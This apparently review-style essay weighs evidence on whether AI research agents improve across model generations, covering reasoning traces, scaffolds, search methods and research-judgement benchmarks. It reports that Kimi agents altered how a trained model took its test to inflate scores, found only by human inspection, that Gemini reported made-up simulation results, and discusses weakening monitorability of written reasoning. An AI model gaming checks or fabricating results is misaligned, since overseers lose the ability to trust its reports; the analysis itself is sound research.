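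The appendix table puts the rate of revision after contrary evidence at 41% for Claude and 21% for GPT-4o, but the text of the same appendix puts it at 4% and 1%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The table is more likely to be right, because its three figures average 25%, close to the 26% in the main results. If the lower figures were correct, the case against current models would be much stronger.

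Even by the higher figures, the best of the three models revised a hypothesis in fewer than half of its traces. The comparison also does not show whether reasoning improves from one generation to the next, because none of the models is a successor to another.

### Could a new generation supply the missing reasoning?

Ríos-García and colleagues propose making reasoning itself a target of training. Their laboratories provide tasks, tools and a way to score an agent's intermediate steps, so a developer could reward a model for testing its ideas and responding to the results as well as for getting the right answer. A model trained this way might learn to write convincing revisions without being guided by them. The proposal implies that Ríos-García and colleagues, like the optimists, think a future base model could do better, so the two sides disagree only about whether ordinary progress will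 be enough.

Some evidence suggests that developers have already supplied part of what is missing. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether models change their beliefs by the right amount. The standard for this is Bayes' rule:

*p*(hypothesis | result) ∝ *p*(result | hypothesis) × *p*(hypothesis)

An agent should multiply its earlier confidence in each hypothesis by how probable that hypothesis made the result, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. If two hypotheses seemed equally likely before a result that is four times as probable under one of them, the agent should be 80% confident in that one afterward.

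The researchers invented worlds with eight classes of protein, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. Each model chose experiments, saw the results and stated how likely each class was. Five models released between 2024 and 2026 all did badly when they had to answer immediately. On average, they gave the true class a final probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian reasoner did.

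Three of the newer models also have a reasoning mode. With it switched on, their updates in the simpler worlds were nearly exact, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, matched the ideal reasoner throughout. In the harder worlds, simulation was the only way to estimate the right probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but had no way to run a simulation, so it reported made-up results. When the researchers let it run Python code, it wrote a proper simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

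This is encouraging for the view that new models can learn to handle evidence, especially since GPT-4o has no reasoning mode. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does have one, but Ríos-García and colleagues don't specify whether they used it. But the protein test is much easier than research in one respect. The models received a complete list of hypotheses and all the probability distributions needed to work out how likely a result was under each one, neither of which a chemist with an unknown sample has.

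A harder part of scientific reasoning is deciding which test to run. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) studied this with a version of Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task. In the original task, people are told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a hidden rule, and they propose other sequences to work out what it is. Many suspect "even numbers going up by two" and try only sequences that fit, such as 8, 10, 12, so they never discover that any increasing sequence follows the rule. Because people are far from perfect at this kind of reasoning, the lack of a human comparison in the trace study matters even more.

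In the AI version, 12 models tried to discover a hidden property of words and their meanings by proposing examples. Reasoning models generally did better than models without reasoning training, and the most successful models tried examples that could prove their own hypotheses wrong. This newer kind of training seems to have made models more likely to test their hypotheses this way, but none came close to the best possible performance.

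It is also too early to rule out help from scaffolds. Ríos-García and colleagues tested whether scaffolds could help by replaying steps from an earlier, successful run and letting the agent continue from there. When the task was predicting material properties, one or two good steps were enough to improve the success rate. On the ion, spectroscopy and synthesis problems, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. The team concluded that scaffolds alone cannot repair the reasoning. But a scaffold could instead require an agent to check its own steps, which is quite different from giving it steps that already worked.

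*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a scaffold, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, that requires an agent to go through the full cycle of hypothesis, test, evidence and belief. An ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. Under the protocol, the agent completed the cycle and tied every change of belief to a particular piece of evidence. A scaffold can therefore produce the steps that were missing from so many traces. An agent might still fill in the required entry without reconsidering anything, so the scaffold should be judged by whether the agent's conclusions improve.

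### When the trace leaves out the reasoning

All of the trace evidence rests on the doubtful assumption that what a model writes reflects how it reaches its answer. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) cites earlier research in which models wrote plausible explanations for answers that were already settled. A trace could therefore contain a revision that had no influence on the conclusion. A model could also revise a belief without writing the change down, and the annotator would then record the belief as unchanged.

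The problem may be getting worse. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models before release, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a common safeguard is to have one AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

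AISI's concern is safety, but if written reasoning is becoming less informative, a repeat of the trace study would also be harder to interpret. If a new model's graphs had fewer hypotheses and revisions, the model might be reasoning less carefully or writing less down. Nobody appears to have repeated the study on models released in 2026.

One improvement would be to check what the agent writes against what the evidence implies. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of how agents plan experiments on chemical reactions, does this in its scoring guide. After each experiment, the guide compares the explanations the agent favours with those that fit the data best. An agent gets no credit for revising its beliefs in the wrong direction. But the method still depends on the agent writing its beliefs down.

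A safer approach is to ignore the trace and check whether the final conclusion fits the evidence. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading models of late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, this way. It gave them 36 claims based on three published studies of Alzheimer's disease, along with raw data on about 5,000 people. For each claim, the models had to choose the participants and the analysis, then decide whether the data supported the claim, contradicted it or left it undetermined.

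In all 18 runs, the models' code reproduced the numbers the models had reported. But Claude and GPT-6 Astra each disagreed with the experts' conclusion in 29 of 108 judgments (27%). All the disagreements were about whether the evidence was strong enough. Neither model ever called a claim supported when the experts thought the data contradicted it, or the reverse. Claude was more often too certain, and GPT-6 Astra was more often too cautious.

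One claim was that people with signs of both amyloid and tau, two proteins linked to Alzheimer's, develop dementia sooner than people with neither. In the experts' analysis, six of the 36 people with both developed dementia, compared with two of the 342 with neither. GPT-6 Astra labeled the claim undetermined in all three runs because there were so few cases, even though its own margin of error ruled out no difference between the groups.

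Claude made the opposite mistake on a claim that faster build-up of tau goes with faster mental decline. In one run, the margin of error around its estimate of the relationship included zero. Claude accepted the claim anyway, partly because 94% of its alternative analyses gave a significant result. But those analyses reused the same people, so they were far from independent confirmations, just as thirty reviews of papers on three ideas are not thirty separate results.

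These errors are subtler than submitting a molecule that the agent has just ruled out. The models also used the data, since their agreement with the experts was 73% with it, compared with 59% for Claude and 41% for GPT-6 Astra without it. Experts may themselves disagree about some of the remaining cases. No older models took this part of the test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement since Claude Sonnet 4.5 is real and how much comes from the different task.

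## The view that search and orchestration set the limit

Even an AI agent that weighs evidence correctly has to decide what to try next, and current agents tend to stay close to what they have already tried. Computer scientists call this hill climbing. If every possible method is a point in a landscape and its height is its score, an agent that only takes small steps upward will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if a much higher one is elsewhere. A better model might climb faster but still stop on the same hill. On this view, progress depends on how a system generates, tests and selects its attempts.

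The main statement of this view comes from Sakana AI itself. In presenting The Agentic Scientist, Lange and colleagues write that autonomous research agents have a limited "ideation radius" and search short-sightedly, so that some do little more than tune settings. According to Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), Roberta Raileanu, who leads the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind, similarly argued in a talk that research agents level off where human researchers keep improving.

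### Search guided by results

The approach goes back to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that treat discovery as a search through computer programs. A language model writes new versions of earlier programs, an automatic test scores them, and the system chooses which programs to show the model in the next round. FunSearch produced new mathematical results, and AlphaEvolve extended the method to algorithms and computing infrastructure.

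In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle to research ideas written in plain English. Earlier studies had found that such ideas often look convincing but fail when carried out, so the team built a system to test them automatically. A model proposes a batch of ideas and turns each into changes to existing code, and a cluster of graphics processors runs the experiments in parallel.

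The first round consists of 50 or 80 new ideas, depending on the problem. In the second round, half of the ideas are variations and combinations of those that beat the starting code. For the other half, the model gets a random sample of earlier ideas and has to propose completely different ones. The share of variations grows in later rounds, so the search gradually narrows.

The team tried this on two problems. The first was post-training, the further training of an existing language model, in this case on mathematics. The starting code used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to each question and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The second was pre-training, in this case training a small language model from scratch to a fixed standard as quickly as possible.

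| Problem | Starting code | Best result of the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training: accuracy on mathematics problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training: time to reach the standard | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human results are 68.8%, from the best student on a Stanford course that set the problem as an assignment, and 2.1 minutes, the record in a public speed contest. The search was therefore competitive with a good student but far behind the contest specialists.

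Si and colleagues also tested whether feedback from the experiments helped. They had GPT-5 propose up to 240 pre-training ideas without seeing any results and kept the best. With the same number of ideas, the search guided by feedback did clearly better from its second round onward. This is direct evidence that how a system searches can matter when the model stays the same.

The model mattered too. Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better solutions as the search went on, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped finding them. Opus 4.5 was the newest of the three, so a better model may get more out of the same search.

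But broad exploration did not always give the best result. In post-training, Sonnet 4.5 found early on that a simpler training objective worked better and then tuned its settings, which happened to produce the best result of any model. About 41% of Sonnet's ideas on this problem were changes to settings, compared with 4% for Opus, whose best result was only 61.6%.

### Why the average can rise without the maximum

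Si and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which, unlike search, changes the model itself to make it more likely to produce ideas that earn a high reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The reward for each post-training idea was the accuracy it achieved, or zero if the code failed.

The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of training, but the best idea in each round got no better. The same thing happened on the pre-training problem, where the team could see why. Versions of two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in a round at the start and 119 by the end. One change was swapping one standard normalisation method for another, and the other was averaging the model's weights over the course of training.

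Simple ideas had an advantage because they rarely crashed. Ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, probably because they were more complicated, and the model learned to reason less. The average score can also rise without better ideas. If the average for post-training ideas that ran had stayed at 0.45, the increase in the share of ideas that ran, from 56% to 76%, would explain the whole gain.

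A researcher who can test many ideas and keep the best one cares about a different quantity. Suppose that each idea independently has a probability *q* of being a breakthrough. The chance of at least one breakthrough among *N* ideas is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

With 128 ideas and a *q* of 1%, the chance of at least one discovery is 72%. If training makes the model more cautious and *q* falls to 0.1%, the chance drops to 12%, even though the average idea may now score higher. These values of *q* are invented, but they show how a model can become more dependable while becoming less likely to discover anything.

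The average scores in the *Nature* article could likewise rise without the best papers getting better. However, Si and colleagues trained one fairly small model on a single prompt for each problem, whereas developers train their leading models on a much wider range of tasks. Si and colleagues also tried rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas. Neither brought clear gains in the first few rounds, but they stopped those runs early, so a better training method might still avoid the problem.

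### How The Agentic Scientist organises research

Lange and colleagues leave the model unchanged and use the scaffold to try to prevent narrow search. A project starts with a working program and a test that scores any new version of it. A meta-controller manages several research agents, called workers, and enforces checks at each stage. The workers follow separate lines of research, and each keeps its own best program.

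Every research cycle involves two agents. The first reads the results so far and proposes an idea, but is not allowed to run code. It has to write a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, a plan, and a list of requirements called rubrics. At least one rubric must be about the measured result and at least one about the implementation. The second agent writes the program, runs the test and records evidence for each rubric. This makes it harder to rewrite the hypothesis after seeing the result.

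The cycle counts as complete only when the program meets every rubric. But a new program replaces a worker's best one whenever it runs correctly and scores higher, even if it doesn't meet the rubrics. The checks therefore do more to record what went wrong than to stop a flawed program from becoming the best one.

After each cycle, a worker shares its conclusions with the others. The system can periodically clear the accumulated history and keep only the best program, so that early conclusions don't bias later work. When the budget runs out, the system takes the best program found by any worker, runs comparisons and ablations on it, and writes the paper. A separate agent checks the paper's numbers and conclusions against the result files.

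One project shows what the designers hope for. The task was to improve a method that converts a long document into small adjustments to a language model's weights, so that the model can answer questions without the document in its prompt. Each test document contained up to four named numbers, and the model had to give the one requested. With Claude Opus 5, the system found that redesigning the network or changing its training never raised accuracy above 51.7%. Using the question to determine which part of the document to use raised accuracy to 90.8%, and two smaller changes raised it to 98.0%.

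This was a change of approach rather than tuning. But the human-written task instructions had already suggested exploring the step that combines the parts of the document, and weighting those parts differently. The same scaffold also got stuck below 50% with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so good orchestration was not enough without a suitable model.

### What the ablations measured

Lange and colleagues say their ablations support the importance of orchestration. The ablations used the post-training problem from Si and colleagues, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the base model, a budget of 50 ideas and three runs of each version. Their comparison of 70 projects can't show whether orchestration matters, because all the projects used the same orchestration.

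The first experiment ran the system with one, two or four workers, and accuracy rose from about 52.7% in every case. Two workers reached about 66% and matched a single worker's best score in less than half the time. They should need about half the time even if they never communicate, though, because they use twice as much hardware at once. Four workers brought no further benefit, perhaps because they concentrated on similar small improvements.

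The second experiment compared two workers that could read each other's conclusions with two that could not. Sharing sped up progress and helped the weaker worker catch up. The final best score was slightly higher with sharing, but the difference was not statistically significant. Three runs per version are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the result only weakly supports the claim that cooperation between agents leads to better discoveries.

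A third experiment kept the orchestration fixed and changed the model and its coding tool. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored about as well as Opus 4.7, in less time and at a quarter of the cost. GPT-5.6 Sol improved less, partly because it obeyed an instruction not to tune settings, which the other models followed less strictly. Lange and colleagues concluded that the base model can significantly affect both the result and the cost.

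The same experiment exposed a weakness in the checks. In two of the three Kimi runs, the agent changed how the trained model took the test, for example by letting it answer several times and scoring the most common answer. This raised the score without improving the training. No rubric prohibited it, and people discovered it only by inspecting the programs.

None of these experiments removed the meta-controller or the rubrics, the most distinctive parts of the design. The only ablation that removed a checking step tested the system's tool for drawing diagrams. An AI judge compared each diagram with one made by a person, giving the system's diagram 100 points for a win and 50 for a tie. The average was 37.5 with the checks and 31.8 without them, and a second judge also preferred the checked versions. Checking seems to help with diagrams, but it may help less with experiments, where errors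 can be much harder to see.

The Agentic Scientist also showed only a small advantage over the simpler search of Si and colleagues, which used Sonnet 4.5 and found its 69.4% solution within the first 150 ideas. The Agentic Scientist's best run reached about 71.9% with a newer model and a more elaborate scaffold. It needed only 50 ideas, but it started from a higher baseline and used different hardware, so the scaffold's contribution is unclear. In both cases, the gains came largely from tuning, simplifying or combining known methods.

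### Does this contradict the *Nature* claim?

The newer paper refines the claim that Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) made in *Nature*. Its ablations do not suggest that the base model is unimportant. Lu, Lu and colleagues had never credited the model alone, since they found in their compute experiment that a larger search improved the generated papers.

The two do differ in what they imply for the future. Developers of research systems could just swap in each new model if the model were all that mattered. But if narrow search is a separate problem, someone also has to improve the scaffold, and a trend measured with one scaffold could flatten even as models keep improving. The ablations are too small to establish that this will happen.

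### Do elaborate searches outperform simple ones?

Some of the gains credited to a complicated scaffold may also come from the model inside it. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, using nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work. They compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same type as AlphaEvolve that Lange and others developed at Sakana AI. One method asks a model for many programs independently and keeps the best. The other also shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran, without favouring those that scored well.

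All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the method that reused earlier programs did so on six. The simple methods finished in one to three hours, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. The team could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so some of the close results may be due to chance.

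This seems to conflict with the finding that guided search beat independent sampling in pre-training. Differences between the problems may explain why. A program for a mathematical problem can contain its own numerical search, so one good attempt may get close to the best possible answer. Improvements to a training recipe often add up, so a system has more to gain from building on what has already worked. The stronger of the two simple methods also learned from earlier attempts, even though it ignored their scores. The results therefore cast more doubt on complicated rules for selecting programs than on the value of learning from experiments.

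### Do better models make scaffolds redundant?

The 1.5% of variation that Ríos-García and colleagues attributed to the scaffold came from comparing two simple single-agent scaffolds, so it doesn't show how much a search by many agents could add. In *Orchestra-o1* (2026), GPT-5 answered 53.9% of questions correctly in ReAct, one of those two scaffolds, and 72.8% in a scaffold that divided the work among specialised agents with the same tools. The questions involved several kinds of media and were not research, but the 19-point gain shows that a comparison of two simple scaffolds can miss a large effect.

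*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) shows the same problem in 166 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Across all runs, the scaffold accounted for 38% of the variation in ability and the model for 53%. But many models appeared in only one scaffold, which made the two effects hard to separate. In the data where models and scaffolds overlapped, the scaffold's share fell to 14% and the model's rose to 81%. Neither figure measures how important scaffolds are in general.

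A given scaffold may help less as models improve. *YouRA* (2026) describes a research system that was tested with four components removed one at a time, including an independent controller, on each of three Claude models. With Sonnet 4.5, every reduced version scored below two rival systems, the template-free AI Scientist and MLR-Agent. With its successor, Sonnet 4.6, every reduced version beat The AI Scientist, and removing the controller made the least difference. The complete system remained the best with each model, so Sonnet 4.6 only partly made up for the missing components.

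Other scaffolds become more useful as models improve. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a test of research ideas, included a prompt to borrow a concept from a distant field. On average, the prompt made ideas more original but less feasible, and the total score hardly changed. The effect was strongly positive for the largest model and negative for small ones. With the next generation of models, scaffolds that correct mistakes may therefore become unnecessary, and scaffolds that require something difficult may start to work.

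### Choosing what to search

The largest improvement in the study by Gideoni and colleagues came from reformulating a problem, not from the model or the search method. The problem, one of nine, was to make a certain number as small as possible. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reduced the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then reformulated the problem so that it was easier to optimise and allowed a wider range of solutions. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and the simple methods reached 0.3482, a further improvement about twenty times as large as the first.

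People had devised both formulations, and the search methods could not change them. The Agentic Scientist goes further and tries to turn a short description of a research goal into a program and a test. Lange and colleagues report that this works for simple tasks, such as packing circles into a square, but can fail for larger ones.

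## The view that judging what is new and worthwhile sets the limit

A thorough search for an answer produces nothing of value if the answer was already known or nobody needed it. According to the last of the four explanations, AI systems carry out projects competently but choose them poorly, and each new generation of models improves much more at carrying them out than at choosing them. In the workshop trial, people made up for this weakness by selecting among The AI Scientist's ideas themselves.

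Whether models' judgement improves with each generation matters most for a forecast. If it improves, poor judgement is a temporary problem, like crashing scripts.

The two rejected papers from the six-day trial of Claude Opus 4.8 show what poor choices look like. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that one scored 2 and the other 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. Both reviewers found the experiments poorly motivated, the contribution missing and the prose very hard to follow. One of them, David Africa, called the choices of method "bizarre" and suspected that the agent had made them after seeing its results. People surveyed for the study gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a weak accept. Most expected the agent to fail because it lacked creativity and judgement.

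The reviewers had written the human papers on the same problems, so they knew the subject unusually well but also had competing answers of their own. The other reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. That is a mistake of reasoning rather than of judgement, so the rejections also fit the view of Ríos-García and colleagues.

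### Three abilities

Research judgement includes at least three abilities: recognising that an idea is already known, predicting whether it will work, and judging whether it would matter if it did. An idea can pass one of these tests and fail another. Averaging a model's weights during training will probably improve the result, but the technique is well known. A faster version of a program that nobody runs may be new and may work, but it would not matter.

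Human experts differ in all three. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recorded AI safety researchers discussing research proposals and had an AI model sort the reasons they disagreed. In 9% of cases, one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. Many of the remaining disagreements had more mundane causes, such as one person misreading the proposal.

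The abilities also differ in how soon anyone can check them. On the day a system proposes an idea, a thorough literature search can show whether it is new. An experiment can show within hours or months whether the idea works, but its importance may take years to become clear.

The AI Scientist relies on its base model to check whether an idea already appears in the literature, and the model may not use the right search terms if an earlier team described the same method in different words. The manuscript will then fail to cite the work it repeats, and a reviewer who reads only the manuscript won't notice unless they already know the earlier paper. AI reviewers may be especially likely to miss the repetition. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which AI-written reviews focused on technical validity and paid less attention to novelty than experts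 did. Papers could therefore earn higher scores from an AI reviewer without containing more new ideas.

A newer base model trained on more papers should recognise more of them. It might also reproduce more of their content without identifying the source, so unattributed reuse may not decline by itself.

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

The best experiment on whether AI systems can propose ideas that work left the later stages to humans. In an earlier study, experts in language processing had rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than ideas from human researchers. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas, written by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 19 of the human ones.

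Each participant chose preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether it came from a person or an AI. Participants could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a paper of at least four pages. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

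| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure at the start and lower on every measure at the end. Their scores fell significantly more, but the final lead of the human ideas could be due to chance, so it is safe to conclude only that the AI ideas lost their advantage. Four or five reviews of the same project are far from independent, and the lead becomes significant for excitement, effectiveness and the overall score when all 181 reviews are counted as if they were. The same problem affects the error bars for The AI Scientist.

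Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and scored the idea accordingly. Some AI proposals also promised more than anyone could reasonably deliver. Six of the 24 called for people to evaluate the output, but participants used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money. One reviewer had praised such a proposal because it would involve native speakers of different languages. None of the human ideas needed this change. Leaving out the six ideas did not change the finding, so most of the decline must have come from disappointing experimental results and from weaknesses that were easier to see in a finished paper, such as missing comparisons with earlier methods.

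The decline in novelty scores is harder to explain, because a failed experiment doesn't make an idea less new. Perhaps the short descriptions had made familiar ideas look original. Or reviewers may have given lower marks for everything when they disliked a paper, since their overall scores were closely correlated with their other scores.

The experiment casts doubt on the reliability of human judgement. In most cases, experts' scores before execution were only weakly correlated with their scores afterwards. For AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so the proposals that most excited experts beforehand tended to excite them less than the others did after execution. People seem to have been better than Claude at proposing ideas that held up, but not very good at predicting which ideas would.

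The results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI. The experiment used only one model, from 2024, and all the ideas concerned prompting techniques. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* lists it among tests that researchers ran once, on models from 2024 and 2025, so the experiment can't show whether the ideas of successive models hold up better.

### Novelty in 2026

More recent comparisons still find AI research less original than human research. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (November 2026) reported on a study of 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories. The agents' research was more rigorous than human research, but it introduced far fewer novel concepts and still needed human guidance.

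The judgement view predicts this combination, with execution ahead of originality. But we would expect the same from any cautious researcher, because familiar questions are easier to study rigorously. Counting new concepts is also an imperfect measure of originality, since many concepts introduced in human papers are never used again. And the comparison with people doesn't show whether the gap is closing.

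In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what AI systems would choose to work on. They gave six current models the literature as it stood in 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, and compared them with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad direction of the researchers' work but fell far short of matching their concrete approaches.

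This test rewards a model for proposing the same ideas as human researchers, even dull ones, and would count a brilliant idea that nobody else thought of as a miss. The result is more worrying because *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do. If the models were missing human ideas because they had more original ones, their range should be wider.

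### Can models pick the better proposal?

TASTE most directly tests whether judgement improves from one generation to the next, because it asks models only to choose. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for experiments in AI safety, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged each set of three, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs.

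The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A model reads both proposals and has to pick the one the researcher preferred. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the team estimates that other experts would agree on 77%.

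The results for five successive versions of Claude Opus show no upward trend:

| Version | Released | Agreement with researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 54% |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 45% |
| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 49% |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 55% |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 51% |

Across all 19 models, the published scores have a correlation of only about 0.02 with release date.

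The sample is small, though. If a model guesses on *n* pairs, the standard error of its score is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

Scores from random guessing on 92 pairs have a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points, so about 95% of guessers would score between 40% and 60%. The 19 models' scores have a standard deviation of 5.1 points, almost exactly what 19 guessers would produce. The best of 19 guessers would be expected to score about 60%, so Fable 5's lead could easily be luck. Likewise, the lowest score, 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not strong evidence that the model is worse than guessing. A model that really was worse than chance would be odd, because it would have to detect differences in quality and then consistently prefer the weaker proposal.

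The test is too small for its flat trend to rule out progress. A straight line through the 19 scores rises by about half a point over the nine months, with a margin of error of roughly nine points, so the models could have closed about a third of the gap between their average of 52% and the human estimate without the test detecting it. The true margin is probably wider, because the 92 pairs come from only 50 proposals, some of which appear ten times. Still, the test should have detected progress across five versions of Opus if it had been as fast as on CORE-Bench Hard, where one new version of Claude Sonnet gained 15 points.

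### How good are the experts' labels?

Researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion and without any filter for confidence, so for an ordinary pair of proposals there was hardly any shared expert judgement for a model to match. The 77% applies only to pairs that passed the filters, and it could have been anywhere from 70% to 82% if the team had trimmed the overrepresented proposals differently. One researcher also supplied about 40% of the labels, so the benchmark partly measures how well models predict that person's preferences.

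A simple calculation shows how much this noise could matter. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability *g*. Two researchers then agree with probability:

*g*² + (1 − *g*)²

An agreement rate of 77% implies that *g* is about 0.87. A perfect judge would therefore match the labels 87% of the time, and a model that matched 60% of them would be right about 64% of the time. This noise somewhat lowers a good judge's measured accuracy but can't reduce it to chance. If the researchers share mistaken beliefs, however, they are right less often than their agreement rate implies.

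The design may also have put the models at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and filtered them in several rounds before the researchers saw any. This filtering may have removed the differences that an AI judge would notice easily and left those that are harder for AI to see. The models also had no discussion partner and, according to a reader's comment on *TASTE*, no web search. The same reader calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and doubted that either side could form a considered opinion.

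Some of the models' errors look easy to fix. When two proposals answered the same question, the models gave too much weight to how closely each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their scores on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. On the 74 pairs that answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. Its overall score also rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer. Baig and colleagues take the 69% as a sign that future models could close the gap, but it is the best model's best result, so it probably overstates how well AI models judge proposals.

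A more basic problem is that nobody carried out the proposals. The labels record what researchers preferred, and in the study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, experts' opinions of an idea did not predict well how the project turned out. A model that predicted results very well could therefore disagree with the labels often and score no better than chance. TASTE is good evidence that newer models have not moved much closer to experts' preferences, but much weaker evidence that they have not become better at recognising proposals that would succeed.

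### Judgement within a project

Newer models do show better judgement when the outcome depends on experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 eight difficult problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. This meant a model gained nothing from being a better programmer, which is an important advantage over most tests of research systems.

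The score compares how much computing a model and a human expert need to reach the same result:

multiplier = expert's experimental computing / model's experimental computing

A model that needs half as much computing has a multiplier of 2. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even its lower end is above the human standard.

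The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. But progress did not speed up when measured by final performance on the problems, where the doubling time was 14.6 months. The two measures can differ because research often brings diminishing returns. If the second half of an expert's budget improves the result only slightly, a model that does slightly better at every stage may reach the expert's final score in half the time. The three-month figure is therefore a poor guide to how quickly results are improving, though the models improved on both measures.

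This is strong evidence against the broad claim that judgement stays the same while execution improves. Choosing the next experiment depends on predicting what will work, and models have become much better at predicting that. But Sherburn supplied the problems, so the models never had to decide whether a question was new or worth answering. The judgement view is more plausible if it is limited to those two decisions.

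### Training judgement, or doing without it

People learn research judgement partly by seeing which projects succeed, and a model might do the same. Si, Hashimoto and Yang suggest training models on the results of past papers to predict whether an idea will work, or using the outcomes of new experiments to improve later ideas. Published papers are a biased sample, though, because failed projects often go unpublished. And when Si and others later trained a small model on the outcomes of new experiments, its average idea improved but its best did not.

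Importance is harder to teach because there is no experiment that measures it. One substitute is citations. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* describes a benchmark called TastyBench that ranks papers by citation velocity:

*V*(*t*) = d*C* / d*t*

Here *C* is the total number of citations a paper has received by time *t*. In practice, the benchmark's creators count citations in fixed periods, fit a straight line to the counts and use its slope. The measure requires few resources and no experts, but a model trained on it could learn which topics are fashionable instead of which are valuable. It would also learn to avoid ideas that researchers take ten years to appreciate.

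Another reply is that a system with poor judgement can try more ideas. If a share *q* of its ideas work, it needs 1/*q* attempts on average to find one that does. That is 50 attempts at 2% and 25 if better judgement raises the share to 4%, which saves as much as halving the time and money spent on each attempt. The participants who spent 103 hours on a single idea could hardly have tried 50. The AI Scientist finishes a paper in 15 hours or less and can work on many at once, so it can be wrong much more often and still find an idea that works.

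In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents had reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The team chose this kind of problem partly because public benchmarks already existed for many of the failures, so the agents could test whether a method worked instead of having to predict it.

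Those benchmarks also fixed in advance what counted as important. The agents could not have learned from more experiments whether deception was worth reducing, or whether someone had already published the same method. And if testing one idea means training a large model or treating patients, a system can't afford to try 50 ideas to find one that works, so it still has to predict which are promising.

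## Do review scores measure the quality of research?

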